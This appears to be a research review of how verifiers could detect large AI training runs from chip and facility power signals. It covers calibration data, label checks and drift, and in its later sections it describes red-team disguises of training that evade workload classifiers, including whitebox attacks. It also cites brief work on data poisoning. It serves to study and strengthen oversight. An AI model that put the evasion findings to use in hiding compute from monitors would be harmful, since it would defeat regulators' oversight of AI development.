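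Power data from whole facilities remain scarce because the largest cloud companies treat them as commercially sensitive, according to Vercellino and colleagues. Companies that lease space in their buildings to several customers often can't see how much power each server uses. In such a building, a labelled recording might have to combine the owner's meter readings with the tenants' job logs.

People with inside access can get closer. Vercellino and colleagues describe a study by Patel and colleagues that measured training and inference in cloud data centres, from single GPUs up to racks or rows. At peak use, training left only about 3% of available power unused, and inference left about 21%. Kimpson and colleagues plan to replace their simulated recordings with external-meter measurements of training on many GPUs, but don't yet have the equipment.

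Chip makers could record known workloads on every chip model they sell. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for power, arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, according to Ansari. A maker doesn't normally see what its customers do with the chips, so it would have to run and label the workloads in its own laboratory.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that chip makers also have commercial reasons to help. Some customers have linked large numbers of gaming GPUs to train AI models, in breach of NVIDIA's terms, and monitoring could help the company stop them. If governments trusted the monitoring, they might also relax export controls, which would give makers more customers. The prospect of more sales gives makers a reason to supply data, but also to leave out the workloads that a classifier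 gets wrong. Buyers, however, may worry about surveillance and trade secrets.

A chip could in principle provide something close to the label itself. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could detect training by observing writes to the memory that holds the model's parameters, though this was not possible when they wrote.

### Public machines, test rigs and benchmarks

Public supercomputing centres have fewer commercial secrets to protect. Kestrel, the machine that Vercellino and colleagues used, has 624 GPUs, and their largest job used 64 of them. Their recording software can attach a machine and job number to the power data, so each reading can be traced to its run.

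A centre like this could also make the missing kind of recording by metering the whole building while its scheduler logs every job. Vercellino and colleagues estimated the load of whole facilities by adding up measured jobs in a simulation, which can't show how the building's power equipment changes the signal. A recording from 624 GPUs would still cover far fewer GPUs than a leading training run uses, and making it would take time away from the centre's scientific users.

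The users' own jobs would add variety, but their labels would depend on what users say the jobs are. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) note in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that public centres will need a way to check that researchers use the machines for their stated purposes, while protecting the researchers' privacy. A centre might therefore want a workload classifier for its own use.

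Independent test rigs are smaller but easier to trust. Through a service for security research, the engineering company Amodo Design hosted the H200 and current probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used. The researchers chose the programs and reloaded the model for every run, so a wrong label would most likely come from a software fault or a misnamed file. Because the recordings are public, others can look for such errors.

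A benchmark such as MLPerf specifies the model, the data and the quality the model must reach, so another laboratory can repeat a labelled run and detect a false label. The repeats won't match exactly. On four Kestrel servers, the same fine-tuning job took 3,171 seconds on average, give or take about 400.

Benchmark runs also have patterns that real jobs may lack. The MLPerf fine-tuning runs used default settings, which paused training every 48 steps to test the model and had each GPU process one example at a time. A classifier trained mostly on such runs could learn to treat the regular pauses as a general feature of training. Recording the benchmark with several settings would reduce this problem.

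Only inspectors could label workloads on the operator's own chips without relying on the operator's word. They could also record the regular electrical cycles of the site's equipment. Kimpson and colleagues compare this to gravitational-wave research, where scientists keep a list of known instrument noise and discard signals that match it. Inspection would require the operator to reveal its code and let foreigners or competitors measure its machines.

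### Sharing without revealing customers' work

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues list privacy-preserving workload classification as an open problem. Nobody yet knows whether the data that providers routinely collect is enough to classify workloads reliably, or to tell whether a training run exceeds a size limit, without exposing what customers are doing.

OpenSAFELY, a British platform, lets researchers analyse patient records where they are stored, with names replaced and the raw data hidden. A verifier could similarly send its classifier to a cloud provider, which would run it on labelled recordings and return only the number of errors, so the customers' recordings would stay with the provider. But the verifier couldn't see whether the labels were right or whether the provider had picked easy cases, so an independent auditor would need access to at least a sample of the provider's records.

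Some governments that supplied seismic data had good reasons to do so. The Soviet Union stood to gain from better yield estimates, because the Nevada formula made its legal tests look like violations. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, each side also received data in exchange for its own. Russia's official list of tests and the full set of American coordinates came out after both countries had stopped testing, when the information was less sensitive. An honest AI operator would also benefit from a monitor with fewer false alarms. The operator could wait to share its recordings until they are no longer sensitive, but by then the chips and software they cover may be obsolete.

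### Checking a supplier's labels

A verifier who receives a recording labelled "inference" has to establish that the readings are genuine and that the chip really was running inference. The main checks each cover part of this:

| Check | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the job on trusted hardware | The declared code does the declared kind of work | Whether the operator's chip ran that code during the recording |
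| Signed telemetry | A particular chip produced the readings, and nobody altered them | What work the chip was doing |
| A sensor owned by the verifier | The operator's readings agree with the power the chip drew | What work the chip was doing |
| Spot inspection | The labels that inspectors checked are right | Whether the other labels are right |

To re-run a job, the verifier needs the code, the inputs and suitable chips. For inference, it can check that the same prompts give the same answers. For training, it can start from saved parameters, repeat some steps, and compare the result with the parameters the operator saved later. Small differences are normal, so both sides have to agree on a tolerance. The trusted chips also need to resemble the operator's. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues cite a finding that common machine-learning software can lose more than 40% of its key functions when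 moved to hardware it wasn't designed for.

The verifier can also compare the power recording from the re-run with the original. Comparing the whole recordings could fail merely because one run took longer. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes dividing a GPU program into segments and comparing each one separately with a trusted recording, allowing for some variation. The program passes only if every segment matches. The program marks the start of each segment with a small signal as it runs. An operator would have to add these markers to its software. A different program could produce them too, so the verifier has to rely on the match between the segments.

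Signed telemetry would prevent an operator from editing the readings undetected. The chip signs each batch of readings with a secret key that the operator can't read. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the batch came from that chip and hasn't changed. If the chip also signs a fresh random number from the verifier, the operator can't pass off an old recording as new.

Existing counters don't offer this protection. Ansari notes that they were designed for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip monitoring, and then another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. O'Gara and colleagues add that protecting chips from physical tampering by a well-funded state is an open problem.

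A signature on the program would reveal more than a signature on the power readings. Some processors can run code in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a fingerprint of what they loaded. If the fingerprint matches a program that inspectors have already examined, the verifier knows what code the chip was running. This comes much closer to proving the label, but if the same code can do both training and inference, the verifier also has to know the program's inputs. Heim and colleagues say such tools would need further development before cloud providers could use them widely to check workloads.

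Without secure chips, the verifier can place its own sensor beside the operator's. If the chip reports steady low power while the sensor shows repeated bursts, the reported readings are probably false. NVIDIA gives an error of about 5% for the power its GPUs report, or 35 watts on an H100 running at 700 watts, so the verifier has to ignore differences that small.

The two instruments must also measure the same thing. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe responds only to fluctuations faster than 34 per second, while the telemetry that Rahman and Tajdari used arrives once a second. The probe could reveal that a chip was busy when its telemetry recorded it as idle, but it couldn't confirm the average power. A verifier who wants to check the operator's readings directly would need a sensor that also measures steady current.

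Inspectors can spot-check labels from any supplier. The number of labels to check comes from the same calculation as the number of runs needed to certify a false-alarm rate. If 5% of the labels in a large collection are false, and inspectors always recognise a false label when they check it, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding one. This works well for careless labelling, but a dishonest operator might need only one false label in 1,000 to hide an important run. Inspectors would then have to check 950 of the 1,000 labels for the same chance of finding it. They should therefore choose more of their sample from large jobs and from recordings that affect the threshold. They also need to see the run in progress or have reliable evidence of the code, because the operator could falsify the job log too.

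These checks work best together. A witnessed run on the operator's chip, with known code and the verifier's own sensor, is strong evidence for both the recording and its label. The verifier can then use less demanding checks on later recordings from the same site and return in person when something doesn't match.

### Legal and voluntary routes to the records

According to Ansari, as of April 2026 none of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had established an independent technical check of the computing figures that developers report. The British approach is voluntary, and the government's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. These tests don't require power recordings of the chips that trained the models.

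Some public bodies receive power data for other purposes. Heim and colleagues mention a European directive that required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity to report their 2023 energy performance by May 2024. The reports include energy use, installed power and data traffic. They may help a regulator find large facilities and compare their energy use with what they declare, but annual figures can't show a training rhythm of about one cycle a second.

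When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, American law gave the government only partial access to workload data. The government could require companies to provide information for studies of the country's industrial base, but this didn't give it a continuing supply of records or a clear way to check them. The Department of Commerce had also proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, which would help establish who rented the chips but not what those customers ran on them.

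Heim and colleagues propose a law that would require providers to keep the relevant records. Regulators could see summaries of computing use on request, but detailed data would stay confidential unless an investigation or court case required it. To provide calibration data, the law would also have to let regulators see detailed recordings when nobody is under suspicion, because a verifier needs many examples of ordinary permitted work.

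Records held abroad are harder to obtain. The European Court of Justice has overturned two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report on a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information.

Voluntary publication avoids some of these obstacles. The labelled recordings from MIT, Kestrel and the H200 rig are public because the researchers chose to release them. Google and Alibaba have published records of jobs on their own clusters. A cloud provider could go further by publishing power recordings of benchmark runs on a large cluster. The recordings would contain no customer data, and other companies with similar hardware could repeat the runs.

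## How do new chips and software degrade the calibration?

Even correctly labelled recordings describe only the chips and software in use at the time of recording. The rock under a region hardly changes in a human lifetime, so seismic corrections fitted to earthquakes from decades ago still work. By contrast, the GPUs that Rahman and Tajdari tested have all come out since 2020 and span four generations. Ansari notes that hardware takes years to design and that new AI chips take even longer to displace the old ones, so a verifier will usually need calibrations for several generations at once.

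A change in the chip, the power path, the software or the mix of workloads affects different features of the signal:

| What changes | Examples | What moves | What may stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | A new generation, more memory | Power level, memory used, clock speed, time per training step | The order of phases within a step |
| Power path | New power supplies, batteries or meters | Size of the swings at the facility meter, and sometimes the average reading | Memory use and utilisation reported by the chip |
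| Software | Number format, power limit, new libraries | Calculations per byte, energy per calculation, clock speed | The need for a backward pass and an update |
| Mix of workloads | Servers that only run prefill, reinforcement learning | How often each signal occurs | The signal of any one program |

New labelled recordings will restore the calibration if new chips or software only shift the signals. But if training and permitted work become indistinguishable at a sensor, no threshold will separate them, and the verifier will need a different sensor.

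A faster chip can move training outside the range that a detector covers. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a Meta data centre with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs and estimate that each does the work of 2.4 H100s. A training job that repeats its cycle 0.9 times a second on H100s would repeat it about 2.2 times a second on GB200s if everything sped up equally. The facility detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated covers only 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. In practice, operators also change the batch size and the number of chips, so the rate could rise or fall.

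### Leaving out one GPU model

Rahman and Tajdari held out each of their nine GPU models in turn, training a classifier on the other eight and testing it on the one held out. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the models and 99.8% for the B200, though their text gives 99.4%. They conclude that a regulator could use one classifier everywhere, even on GPU models it has never sampled.

Classifiers trained on a single GPU model did worse. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they were trained on one data-centre model and tested on another, but classifiers trained on one consumer card often fell below 50% on data-centre chips. Differences in memory may be part of the reason. The smallest card has 6 gigabytes and the B200 has 192, so a decision tree trained on the small card can't learn to distinguish 20 gigabytes in use from 150. Rahman and Tajdari consider training on a single GPU model irrelevant to governance,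 because a regulator would have data from many chips.

Their pooled result is still weaker evidence about future chips than it looks, because most of the models had a close relative in the training data:

| Generation | GPU models in the set |
|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 with 40 GB, A100 with 80 GB |
| Ada Lovelace | RTX 4050 (laptop) |
| Hopper | H100 80GB, H100 NVL, H200 |
| Blackwell | RTX 5080, RTX 5090, B200 |

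When Rahman and Tajdari left out one A100, the other A100 was still in the training data. Only the RTX 4050 had no other chip from its generation in the data, and it is a laptop chip that nobody would use to train a leading model. The B200 result is the most informative, because the only other Blackwell chips were consumer cards with at most a sixth of its memory. The accuracy of over 99% on the B200 is encouraging, but it comes from only one chip.

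Many of the workloads that ran on the left-out chip also ran on the other eight GPU models, so the classifier could already have learned what they look like. When Rahman and Tajdari trained and tested on separate runs from the same GPU, accuracy was 95.1% for the RTX 4050 and 97.6% for the RTX 5090, compared with 100% for classifiers trained without any data from those cards. Data from eight other chips was apparently more useful than a small amount from the chip being tested, either because there was more of it or because it covered more of the programs.

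A harder test would be to train the classifier only on older chip generations, then test it on a new generation running unfamiliar programs. The test should also include other manufacturers' chips. Ardestani and colleagues have used their power-planning method for AMD GPUs and Meta's own AI chips as well as NVIDIA's, so a verifier at one company might have to monitor all three. The nine readings in Rahman and Tajdari's set come from an NVIDIA software library, and other chips would need equivalents.

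Removing absolute levels from the features only partly protects the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari propose for deployment. Its first forest, which separates AI work from other work, still uses absolute levels; only the second, which separates training from inference, omits them. On an unfamiliar chip, the first forest could classify real training as non-AI work, so it would never reach the second.

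### The same chip on another day

Calibration can also drift when the chips and software stay the same. Kimpson built short references from four minutes of decode each. They flagged 29% of decode from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of their own run. Each reference held only ten windows, and the 11% suggests that this was too few even for one run. The rise from 11% to 29% may come from drift, though some of it may reflect differences in how he made the recordings. Two runs that followed the same protocol two days apart flagged 22% of each other.

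A longer reference that spanned several days was much more stable. Across five decode runs on four days, it flagged only the first window of each run, or 5 of 850 windows. Three of those runs were part of the reference, but the rate was just as low on the other two.

The signal from an idle chip varied more. The same monitor flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next. The digitiser that recorded the signal is a possible cause, because it had no filter to keep very fast signals from distorting slower ones. At idle, where the current is small, the distortion could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real signal. Kimpson didn't test whether a filter would remove the difference. Anyone who replaces such a digitiser should therefore record the idle reference again, even if the chip is the same.

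### Published recordings on another rig

Kimpson also tested whether a classifier built on someone else's recordings would work on his own. He used the public traces from Gargiulo and Kulp to rebuild their two classifiers. He fitted the first to traces of ordinary training, inference and non-AI work, and added traces of disguised training for the second. Both rigs used an H200, so the chip was nearly the same, but the models and the recording equipment differed.

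| Kimpson's recordings | Flagged as training by the first classifier | Flagged by the classifier that also learned disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Decode | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill | 2.4% | 100% |

The decode result is encouraging because Gargiulo and Kulp's inference traces contain no decode. But adding disguised training workloads to the training data apparently made the second classifier treat all of Kimpson's prefill as training. This would not have been apparent from the overall false-alarm rate, because decode windows outnumbered prefill windows by five to one. The second classifier flagged only 16.7% of all inference windows, which is below Kimpson's limit of 20%.

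Kimpson's rebuilt versions used fewer features and a much lower sampling rate than the originals. Even on Gargiulo and Kulp's own traces, he reached only 91% accuracy, against their 97%. These differences may have affected how well either classifier transferred, but they can't by themselves explain why the two disagreed about prefill, since he processed the recordings in the same way for both.

### Smoothing for the power grid

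The power swings of large training runs can strain the grid, so operators have a reason to smooth them even if they aren't trying to evade verifiers. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) tested ways to do this on real hardware and in a simulator in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*. According to *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026), conditions for connecting to the grid could limit the size and frequency of these swings. An operator who met such conditions would also weaken the training signal that a facility meter picks up.

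NVIDIA builds storage into the power supplies of its GB300 racks. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* gives the capacity as 65 joules per GPU. In a test that trained a language model, the new power supplies largely eliminated the swings in the power drawn from the grid and reduced its peak by 30%. The energy needed to flatten one training cycle is roughly

E = ΔP × r(1 − r) × T

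where ΔP is the drop in a GPU's power during communication, r is the share of the cycle spent computing and T is the length of the cycle. With a drop of 300 watts, a one-second cycle and 70% of the time spent computing, which is within the range that *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) gives for training, E is 63 joules, just within the capacity. A two-second cycle would need 126 joules. Capacitors also can't release all their energy at a useful voltage, so slower or deeper swings would probably still reach the meter.

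Batteries can smooth much slower changes. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a rack power supply that spreads sudden changes in demand over thirty seconds or more, far longer than a typical training cycle.

Meta used software instead. Ardestani and colleagues run a program on each GPU that does useless arithmetic whenever the training job leaves the arithmetic units free. The program can draw nearly 800 watts, and it gives up the units when the job needs them. On a very large training cluster, it removed the training pulses completely and reduced performance by less than 3%. Users turn it on with a single setting.

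The method of smoothing determines which sensors can still detect the rhythm:

| Method | Facility meter | Current probe on one chip | Chip telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage in the rack | Rhythm weak or absent | Rhythm remains | Readings still vary with the work |
| Useless arithmetic on the GPU | Rhythm absent | Dips probably filled in | Power steadier, but memory traffic may still vary |

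The chip-level entries for Meta's method are inferences from how the program works. The program doesn't use the GPU's main memory, so memory traffic might still rise and fall with training.

Partial smoothing of the power load may reduce detection only slightly. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, detection fell by half only when the power equipment blocked nearly all the signal near the training rhythm. Removing half the signal lowered detection by at most two percentage points. They didn't model energy storage large enough to flatten the load entirely. They suggest placing a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with training. Neither placement would help if the load were smoothed by arithmetic on the GPU itself.

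If operators smooth power during training but not during inference, a classifier could learn that steady, high power means training. It would then fail when someone turned smoothing off for training or on for inference. NVIDIA's smoothing can also make an idle chip look busy, because the GPU can keep drawing power after a job stops in case the work resumes.

Ordinary power settings raise similar problems. NVIDIA's *Power and Thermals* describes ready-made profiles for training and inference that change the power limit and clock speeds. If every training recording uses one profile and every inference recording uses the other, a classifier may learn to recognise the profile instead of the workload. Recording each workload under both profiles would prevent this. Power smoothing can have up to five profiles of eight parameters each, according to NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information*, so a label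 should list the parameter values rather than just "smoothing on".

Operators may also change a power limit after the chips are installed. Meta planned for 960 watts per GB200 and later allowed 1,020, which made training about 2% to 3% faster. The higher limit would hardly change the training rhythm but could raise average power by up to 6%. A lower limit can affect workloads unequally. Cutting it from 1,200 watts to 1,000 slows heavy arithmetic but not memory, so training and prefill would draw less power, while decode, which depends mainly on memory speed, might draw almost as much as before.

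Meter readings need their own calibration. Ardestani and colleagues found that rack power supplies consistently overstated power. They corrected for this by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which agreed closely with more accurate sensors upstream. Such a correction changes the recorded power level even if the chips do the same work. The power supplies also average each reading over a second, twice the longest window that Kimpson and colleagues found workable for detecting training, so an operator's routine power logs may barely show the rhythm of training.

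### Training and inference become more alike

Developers increasingly store numbers in fewer bits to save time and memory. If a program switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers throughout, it moves half as many bytes for the same number of calculations, so its arithmetic intensity doubles. A threshold that separates training from inference when both use 16-bit numbers could fail if only one of them switches to 8-bit.

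Some operators run prefill and decode on separate servers. When one chip does both, short bursts of prefill interrupt long stretches of decode. On a dedicated prefill server, large forward passes run almost back to back. Kimpson and colleagues warn that such servers might produce a cycle like that of training. A classifier calibrated only on chips that do both has no examples of dedicated prefill or decode servers.

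Reinforcement learning moves the other way, since it makes a training job look more like inference. Suppose a classifier flags 98.9% of windows with ordinary training and 3.06% of the rest, as Rahman and Tajdari's does, and a reinforcement-learning job spends 70% of its time generating answers. The share of the job's windows that it flags would be about

0.3 × 98.9% + 0.7 × 3.06% ≈ 32%

If generating answers takes 90% of the time, the share of flagged windows falls to about 13%. A verifier who investigated only jobs with more than half their windows flagged would catch ordinary training but miss both of these jobs, even though the classifier recognised each phase as well as before. To recalibrate, the verifier would need recordings of whole reinforcement-learning jobs and a new rule for combining the windows.

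### When to record again

Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Kimpson tested a recalibration schedule. A verifier could build one around a few jobs whose code and settings never change: idle time, decode, prefill, a short ordinary training run, and a training run that closely resembles the declared work. If the signals from these jobs change, something has changed in the chips, the power path or the system software. If they stay the same while alarms on the operator's own work increase, the mix of workloads has probably changed. Running the old software on a new chip before updating it would separate the effect of the chip from the effect of the software.

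The procedure could be:

1. Record the fixed jobs in at least ten sessions on different days.
2. Repeat them every week, and after any change to the chips, firmware, drivers, power settings or serving software.
3. Compare each job's average score with its scores in earlier sessions.
4. If a score has drifted too far, or the monitor misses a training run, stop relying on the monitor and make new recordings.
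5. Refit the monitor, set its threshold on recordings from other days, and test it on permitted work and training that were used for neither.

For step 3, the verifier can use the outlier test that seismologists designed for newly monitored regions, replacing the known earthquakes with the job's earlier sessions. Windows from one run are too similar to count as separate sessions.

If the scores are roughly normally distributed and the verifier accepts a 1% chance of a false warning, a new session sets off a warning when its average score differs from the average of the earlier sessions by more than about 5.0 standard deviations with five earlier sessions, 3.4 with ten and 2.9 with twenty. Checking five jobs weekly would then produce two or three false warnings a year, which is tolerable if re-recording takes a few hours.

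A fall in the scores matters as much as a rise, because it can cause the monitor to miss training runs without any warning. The verifier should also track the gap between the threshold and the lowest-scoring training run. In Kimpson's experiment that gap was only 0.029, so a drift too small to trigger the test could still close it.

What to record again depends on the change:

| Change | New recordings |
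|---|---|
| New chip model | All permitted workloads and training runs, on one server and on a large cluster |
| Power limit, profile or smoothing | The fixed jobs at every setting the operator may use |
| Power supplies, storage or meter | The fixed jobs, with the old and new meters side by side if possible |
| Drivers, number format or serving software | The fixed jobs and every declared workload that uses the new software |
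| New declared workload | That workload, for both the fit and the threshold |
| Unexplained drift | The fixed jobs on several days, then whatever they show to have moved |

Calibrating a facility meter also requires new recordings of the site's normal load when no training is running, because a few test jobs don't reproduce that load. Kimpson and colleagues suggest generating artificial traces from each recording as an alternative.

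New chips are the most demanding case but also the most predictable. Ardestani and colleagues began planning the power supply 6 to 12 months before the chips were generally available. After installing the chips, they ran a benchmark model and checked the power readings with an oscilloscope. A verifier could make its recordings at the same stage, before the chips go into normal use. Rahman and Tajdari's runs averaged five GPU-minutes, so running each of their 162 workloads once would take about 14 GPU-hours. Recordings on a large cluster would take far more GPU-hours, because they would occupy thousands of chips that the operator wants to use.

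When a check reveals drift, the verifier can't immediately tell when the drift began, so every result since the last check that found no drift is in doubt. If the verifier has kept the raw recordings, it can rescore them with the new calibration.

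## What happens to the calibration when training is disguised?

New chips and software change a workload's signals incidentally, but an operator who wants to hide training changes them to evade the classifier. The operator can try many disguises in private, keep the one that the verifier's sensors handle worst, and use it for the whole run. The verifier's labelled set is therefore least likely to contain the recordings the verifier most needs.

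The checks that reveal ordinary drift are little help against disguised training. A verifier who re-records a few fixed jobs every week will find the same signals, because the chips and their system software haven't changed. The classifier won't flag a successfully disguised job, and the operator won't supply the label the verifier needs to correct the threshold.

Average detection rates also mean less when operators can choose their disguise. Suppose a classifier detects 99% of training under each of nine disguises and 40% under a tenth. It would detect 93% of training if operators picked a disguise at random. But an operator who had tested all ten would pick the tenth, and the detection rate would be 40%.

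### Leaving out a family of disguises

Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguises over five rounds. In each round they devised new ones that exploited the current classifier's weaknesses, then refitted the classifier with recordings of those disguises. In the last round, the attacking side could examine the classifier.

Once the classifier had learned from a family, it detected 100% of the training in that family. This result is weak evidence that it would catch a real operator, who has no reason to use a disguise that the verifier has already recorded. A harder test left each family out of the data in turn, fitted the classifier to ordinary work and the other families, and measured how much of the missing family the classifier detected.

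The classifier's average detection rate on missing families was 92.2%. The rate was 100% for nine of the 20 families, below 90% for five, and 43% for the hardest. Excluding the two families whose attackers had access to the classifier's internals raises the average to 95.2%, but the rate was still only 59% for one family whose attackers had no such access.

A verifier could do worse than this when a new disguise first appears. The table compares the classifier that existed when each round began with the refitted ones:

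| Round | Detected by the existing classifier | Detected after learning from other families | Detected after learning from the same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% | 100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% | 100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% | 100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, attackers could examine the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% | 100% |

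In the third round, the existing classifier detected only about half of the newly disguised training. The refitted classifier did much better on a family of disguises left out of its training data, partly because it had learned from other disguises devised in the same round. The researchers had also added new features after seeing how the attacks worked, so even a left-out family could influence the classifier. The first column of rates is therefore closer to what a verifier should expect when an operator tries a new disguise.

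Gargiulo and Kulp ran a similar test with their current probe, using four families and 17 language models. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for the average over the models, with the three easier families combined.

| What the classifier had learned from | Three easier families | Hardest family |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work only | 74–100% | 30–74% |
| Ordinary work and the other three families | 99–100% | 48–88% |
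| All four families, but not the language model in the test | 100% | 86–100% |

Workloads were harder to classify when the disguise was unfamiliar than when the language model was. A verifier with a limited budget might therefore gain more from recording another kind of disguise than from recording known disguises on more models.

Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that checks directly for the brief fall in current during an optimiser update. With it, the classifier detected at least 98% of the hardest family without having been trained on that family's recordings. But they designed the rule after finding this weakness, so the result no longer measures performance on an unexpected disguise. They also chose the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their ordinary recordings. When they instead set the threshold on some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, the rule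 did add false alarms.

False alarms are easy to overlook in these tests because every recording in a missing family is training, so a classifier could score 100% by calling everything training. Kimpson found signs of a trade-off between catching disguised training and avoiding false alarms when he applied classifiers built on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings to his own. The classifier that had learned only from ordinary work missed a disguised run completely. The one that had also learned from disguises detected that run and two others like it, but it also mislabelled all his prefill as training.

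### Watching for a whole day

A large training run lasts for weeks or months, so an operator has to keep it hidden through many recordings. Kimpson and colleagues used their simulated facility power meter to test how much the repeated recordings help a verifier.

They tried eight disguises at a total of 46 settings. Their tracker detected at least 95% of five-minute recordings at 43 of the settings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It missed 55% at the worst setting and 73% with a further variant.

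To judge a whole run, they combine the evidence from successive recordings. For each one they calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated recordings without the large training run that score at least as high. They convert it into a factor

e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiply the factors together as the day goes on. A recording with a p of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while one with a p of 1 halves it. Without a hidden run, the factors average about 1, so the product rarely grows large. The verifier raises an alarm when it passes 1,000. Five consecutive recordings with a p of 0.01 would be enough. If the recordings are independent, this rule keeps the chance of a false alarm below 0.1% however long the verifier watches.

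With the variant that hid 73% of single recordings, the rule caught 44% of 200 simulated runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. With the disguise that hid 55% of them, the rule caught every run within six hours.

More time would hardly help with the runs the rule missed. For 25 of them, the product doesn't grow on average, so the rule would probably never catch them. The misses were concentrated in runs with particular properties, and an operator who knew those properties could try to give them to every run. For this variant, a better scoring method raised the share of five-minute recordings detected from 28% to only 36%.

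### What disguise costs the operator

Defenders of monitoring reply that an operator must give something up to conceal training. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can shift training's extra energy use around or train less, but can't eliminate the extra use. However, Kimpson and colleagues found that energy use only loosely indicates the amount of computation, which weakens this constraint.

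Measurements of the cost come from small experiments:

| Study | Measured cost | Equivalent for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 28–69% lower training throughput | 1.4 to 3.3 times as long to process the same text |
| Kimpson and colleagues, two most effective disguises | 93–267% more computation to reach the same loss | 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computation |

Loss is the measure of a model's error that training tries to reduce. The two disguises in the second row did not slow the chips down, but the model learned less from each piece of text. A verifier who looked only at throughput would wrongly conclude that these disguises did not hinder training.

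Disguises that hide more recordings don't necessarily add more computation or training time. In the simulated facility, the variant that hid 73% of recordings used 93% more computation, while the one that hid 55% used 267% more. Another disguise hid 24% of recordings at a setting that added 159% to the training time, but only 12% at a setting that added 375%.

These figures are also upper limits on the minimum overhead of an effective disguise, because somebody may find a more efficient one. Kimpson and colleagues reduced one variant's overhead from 93% to 81% by adjusting the training settings to suit it. They measured learning overhead on a model with only 30 million parameters, and theory had predicted 163% for the disguise that measured 267%, so the overhead for a leading model is hard to estimate from either number.

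With 93% more computation, a hidden run planned for 100 days would take 193 days or need nearly twice as many chips. This might deter a company racing its competitors, but a government might accept it. Scher and Thiergart make the same point about governments and throttled training. Rahman and Tajdari consider the remaining options uneconomic for the largest models, but they did not measure costs.

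### Deceiving several sensors at once

Another reply is that an operator must fool every sensor at once. A change that makes one signal look harmless may make another look strange. Rahman and Tajdari saw this in their smart-plug readings. The desktop computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than its GPU's reported power during ordinary AI and scientific work, and 180 to 230 watts more under four of the disguise families.

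They did not fit a classifier to both signals, so the improvement in detection is unknown. Two sensors can also share a weakness. The hardest family for Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe was the same general kind as the hardest for Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry. The disguises that worked best against the simulated facility meter were a different kind, which Gargiulo and Kulp did not test. Separate experiments cannot show whether one disguise would defeat all three sensors, or what it would cost.

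Large runs give the verifier another advantage because their chips have to exchange data. Rahman and Tajdari devised four families of disguises for training on several GPUs. When they left each family out of the calibration data, the classifier still detected at least 99.6% of the training. This is encouraging for the runs that matter most, although their largest system had eight GPUs.

### Red-team recordings and secret tests

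A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Recordings of a red team's disguised training runs are the closest thing a verifier has to known cases of cheating. Gargiulo and Kulp have released 680 such recordings, and Rahman and Tajdari have published the code for their disguised workloads.

The label on a recording of disguised training should also include how much the disguise slowed the run and how well the model learned. Otherwise, a collection could fill up with disguises that are hard to detect but too wasteful for anyone to use. All the available sensors should record each run at the same time, so that researchers can test whether a disguise that hides training from one sensor also hides it from the others.

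Publishing everything would also help operators, who could practise disguising training against the same data. In Rahman and Tajdari's last round, the attacking side could examine the existing classifier, and the classifier's detection rate fell to as little as 6%. They treat this as a disaster for the verifier, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier.

*whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, a LessWrong reply to their paper, recommends a system that doesn't depend on keeping the classifier secret. The algorithm and the measurements would be public, but the verifier would keep the measurement schedule and the random choice of samples secret and change them when necessary. On the related problem of data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data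 poisoning* suggests that companies may need to restrict access to some audit details. It also proposes experiments in which a red team attempts an attack and a blue team tries to detect it.

A verifier could publish some disguised recordings for development and keep other families of recordings as a secret test set. An independent body could hold the secret recordings and report only the detection and false-alarm rates. But if developers adjust the classifier after every score, they gradually fit it to the secret recordings without ever seeing them, and the test becomes less reliable. The body would have to move old families into the public data and replace them with new ones.

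The replacements should come from people who did not build the classifier. In all the studies of disguised training described here, the researchers who developed the detector also devised the disguises, so they may have overlooked the same weaknesses in both. A fairer trial would fix the classifier and its threshold first, then give several outside teams a set amount of time and computing power to defeat it. Researchers should report the detection rate on the first attempt and the resources each attack used. The new recordings should go into the calibration data only afterwards.

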